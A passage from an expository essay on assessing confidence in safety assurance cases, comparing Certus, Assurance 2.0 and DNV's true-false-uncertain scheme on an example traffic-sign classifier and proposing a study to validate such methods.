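Diemert and Weber modelled these times and did not time any users. They chose the two main settings by intuition, with five minutes for each judgement about evidence and thirty seconds for each decision about a reasoning step. Belief functions take twice as long mainly because the user rates both a decision and the confidence in it, and each rating is set at five minutes. If both ratings together took five minutes, the total would be about 15 hours. Without default settings, Certus would need over 10,000 decisions, far more than the other two. Diemert, who designed Certus, also works for a company that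 sells assurance-case tools, as the paper discloses.

Two or three days of work is not much for a safety-critical product. But five minutes only gives the engineer time to enter a judgement. Justifying it would take far longer, because she would have to train forty networks and measure how often her heat-map method is right.

Diemert and Weber report that their earlier survey of practitioners, conducted with Caleb Shortt, found the extra effort to be a key barrier to adopting such methods. Bloomfield and Rushby add that the practitioners doubted whether a nuanced assessment could be "reduced to a number" and whether the results were trustworthy. Faster tools would remove the barrier of extra effort but would not resolve these doubts.

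### Assurance 2.0: weigh the evidence, then reason logically

*Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) describes an approach that gives numbers a much smaller role. Reviewers decide whether each piece of evidence is strong enough to accept the claim it supports. If it is, they treat the claim as true and reason from it with ordinary logic.

To judge the evidence, they ask how much it changed their minds. A probability can't show this, because someone may have been almost sure of the claim beforehand. Confirmation measures compare the situation with and without the evidence. Two of the best known are named after John Maynard Keynes and the codebreaker I. J. Good:

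```
Keynes = log [ P(claim | evidence) / P(claim) ]
Good   = log [ P(evidence | claim) / P(evidence | claim is false) ]
```

Good's measure is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. The table applies both measures, with logarithms to base 10, to three findings about the sign classifier. The first uses the engineer's verbal judgements that her maps would be "very likely" (0.91) if the network relied on the sign and "likely" (0.75) if it didn't. The second is a clean result from the method she tested on forty networks, and the third is invented.

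| Finding | Belief before | Likelihood ratio | Belief after | Keynes | Good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat maps, judged in words | 0.90 | 1.2 | 0.92 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Clean result from a tested method | 0.50 | 8 | 0.89 | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| Very strong finding | 0.90 | 100 | 0.999 | 0.05 | 2.00 |

The first two findings leave her about equally sure, but both measures show that the heat maps contributed almost nothing. The third finding scores highest on Good's measure but below the second on Keynes'. If she already gives a claim a probability of 0.90, Keynes' measure cannot exceed 0.05, however strong the new evidence is. A threshold of 0.1 on that measure would therefore exclude the best evidence in the table.

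Bloomfield and Rushby know that the measures can rank evidence differently, and they advise against turning any of them into a rigid numerical test. They want assessors to experiment with numbers until they have a feel for what counts as strong evidence, then judge mostly in words. They also separate the measured claim (in the engineer's case, "the maps highlight the sign") from the useful claim that somebody wants to draw from it ("the network relies on the sign"), and they apply the measure to the useful claim.

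The rest of the argument has to be deductive, meaning that if the supporting claims are true, the conclusion must be true. If a step is not deductive, the team adds the missing assumption or labels the whole case "inductive" so that reviewers know to be more sceptical. The team also records each defeater with its answer, so that a later reviewer with the same doubt can see how the team dealt with it.

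The team cannot remove every doubt. For example, a system built to survive two simultaneous faults might face three. The team estimates how likely such an event is and how bad it would be, then either revises the design or accepts the risk and records it as a residual doubt. The evaluators finish with a "sentencing statement", in which they explain how they understand the system, how they assess the case and whether they would deploy.

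### True, false or uncertain

Hafver and colleagues, most of whom work at the Norwegian assurance company DNV, go further and remove the probabilities. They mark a claim "true" or "false" only if the knowledge behind it is strong, and otherwise "uncertain". Knowledge is strong if it meets four criteria:

- The evidence points consistently one way, there is enough of it, it is representative, and somebody has actively looked for counter-evidence.
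- Its interpretation is clear and uncontroversial, and somebody has checked for biases and hidden assumptions.
- The source is trustworthy and has no conflict of interest, or an independent party has verified the evidence.
- The method is a recognised one, correctly applied, or independent experts have examined it and found it suitable.

If the knowledge is weak, the team may still adopt the claim as an assumption, provided someone can enforce it or would notice if it stopped being true.

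Claims then combine by three-valued logic. Each reasoning step also has a justification, which explains why the supporting claims are enough for the conclusion:

```
justification true                → conclusion has the value of its support
justification false or uncertain  → conclusion is uncertain
```

This rule suits test evidence well. If the test images turn out not to represent the road, the engineer no longer knows whether her network is safe, but she hasn't learned that it is unsafe.

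The worked example is a machine-learning tool that looks for cracks in photographs. The top claim is that it performs on par with an expert who inspects the structure up close. In the available evidence, the tool does as well as experts looking at the same photographs. Hafver and colleagues consider this knowledge strong and mark the claim true. They also suppose that the test photographs resemble those from real inspections. They treat it as an assumption that the photographs cover as much of the structure as a physical inspection would, because the team can control this coverage.

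One remaining defeater is that experts might find more cracks on site than in photographs. Nobody knows whether they would, so the justification for using photographs is uncertain, and so is the top claim. The team's next step is to send experts to structures that they have also judged from photographs, rather than to collect more test photographs, which would not help.

The engineer's heat maps would probably fail on interpretation, because experts disagree about what such maps mean, and they might also fail on method. Her claim that the network relies on the sign would therefore count as uncertain. It would still count as uncertain if better evidence raised her probability for the claim from 60% to 95% without settling the disagreement, so the scheme gives a team no credit for partial progress.

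### The number behind the threshold

Critics can object that a threshold is only a hidden number, and the objection has some merit for both alternatives. In Assurance 2.0, somebody decides how much weight of evidence is enough. The DNV criteria avoid figures but require "enough" evidence, and the crack detector has to be "on par" with experts. If the experts find 90 out of 100 cracks and the tool finds 88, somebody has to decide whether the tool is on par.

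Thresholds also discard information. Suppose an argument needs twenty independent claims and reviewers accept each at 95%. Under logical rules, all twenty then count as true, but the chance that they are all true is only 36%. Teams using Assurance 2.0 can catch this by calculating probabilities afterwards, but those using the DNV method can't, because once a claim is "true" the calculation doesn't show how close it came to being uncertain.

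But quantitative methods need a threshold too, since a company either releases a system or doesn't. Graydon and Holloway point out that few of the twelve techniques include a score that would justify a release. The threshold still has to be set at the end, on the output of a long calculation that nobody has validated. A threshold on a single piece of evidence is easier to argue about, because reviewers can examine the evidence. For heat maps, this is a strong reason to prefer the alternatives, at least until a conversion method has a track record.

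### Using numbers to find the doubts that matter

Numbers may still be useful for deciding what to investigate. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend them for such "what if" questions but attach little value to the totals. In their simplest calculation, an argument has four levels, every step rests on four claims, and the team is 99% sure of each claim at the bottom. Confidence in the top claim is then under 8%. Aircraft have a far better record than that, so the total is too pessimistic, but comparing the totals for two versions of an argument can still show which is weaker.

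The engineer could vary one input at a time in the conditional deduction that gave her 0.935:

| Input | Range tried | Overall figure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of signs found in the test | 0.962 to 0.989 | 0.921 to 0.946 | 2.5 points |
| Probability that the network relies on the sign | 0.84 to 0.95 | 0.901 to 0.953 | 5 points |
| Share of signs found if it relies on the background | 0 to 0.977 | 0.891 to 0.977 | 9 points |

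More ordinary test images would help least, because the largest doubt is how the network would perform if it relied on the background. If it finds as many signs at sites with misleading backgrounds as it did in the original test, she no longer needs to work out what the heat maps mean, because the overall figure is 0.977 whichever explanation is right.

However, the order depends on the ranges. If she allows that the probability in the second row could be as low as 0.5, the overall figure could drop to 0.74, and that row becomes the most important. Experts tend to give ranges that are too narrow, so she should try wide ones. Hafver and colleagues extend their warning about false precision even to this use of probabilities. That warning is a good reason to keep the totals out of the safety case, but not to skip the exercise, because it can change which test a team runs next.

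### A study that could settle it

Graydon and Holloway propose three tests for a confidence method. The method should give similar results when different people apply it to the same argument, and when it is applied to different but acceptable arguments about the same system. The third test is that systems with higher scores should have fewer accidents. This test is the important one, because a method that always gives "medium" would pass the first two. It is also the hardest to carry out, since accidents are rare and companies keep their safety arguments confidential.

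Machine learning offers a way around this, because researchers can build hundreds of systems and measure how often each one fails. A study of the sign classifier could work as follows:

1. Researchers train several hundred networks, some of which rely on cones or other shortcuts of varying strength. All of them do about equally well on the ordinary test images. The researchers then measure each network's miss rate on a much larger set of road images, including sites without cones, and choose networks so that about half meet the 5% target.
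2. Before anyone looks at a heat map, they publish the claim, the conversion table, the rule for combining evidence and the score needed for release.
3. They assign engineers at random to four groups. One sees only the test report. The others also see heat maps, and they respectively use their own judgement, the conversion method, or the true-false-uncertain scheme. At least two engineers in each group assess each network.
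4. Every engineer decides whether to release the network, and those in the first three groups also give a probability that it meets the target.

Researchers can compare all four approaches by counting how many bad networks each group released and how many good ones it held back. For the probabilities they can use the Brier score, the average squared error, on which someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. If engineers with only the test report score 0.20 and those with converted heat maps also score 0.20, the conversion has added nothing, however consistent its users are. If the conversion group does better than the first group but no better than engineers who interpret the heat maps using their own judgement, the heat maps are useful but converting them adds nothing.

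The same study can check the other two properties. The difference between the scores that two engineers give the same network measures repeatability. Giving some engineers an argument that divides the same hazards more finely would show whether the score depends on the argument's layout.

The sample has to consist of different networks, because ten assessments of one network share its peculiarities. High scores take the most networks to check. If a method gives each of 300 networks a 99% chance of meeting the target, about three should miss it if the scores are accurate, and nine misses would be strong evidence of overconfidence. Checking scores of 99.9% with the same precision would take about 3,000 networks.

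Planted shortcuts may be easier to find than natural ones, so the researchers should also set aside networks with a kind of shortcut that wasn't used to design the conversion table, and report those results separately. Companies could extend the study to real products by filing their scores with a regulator before release, so that somebody can later compare them with incident reports.
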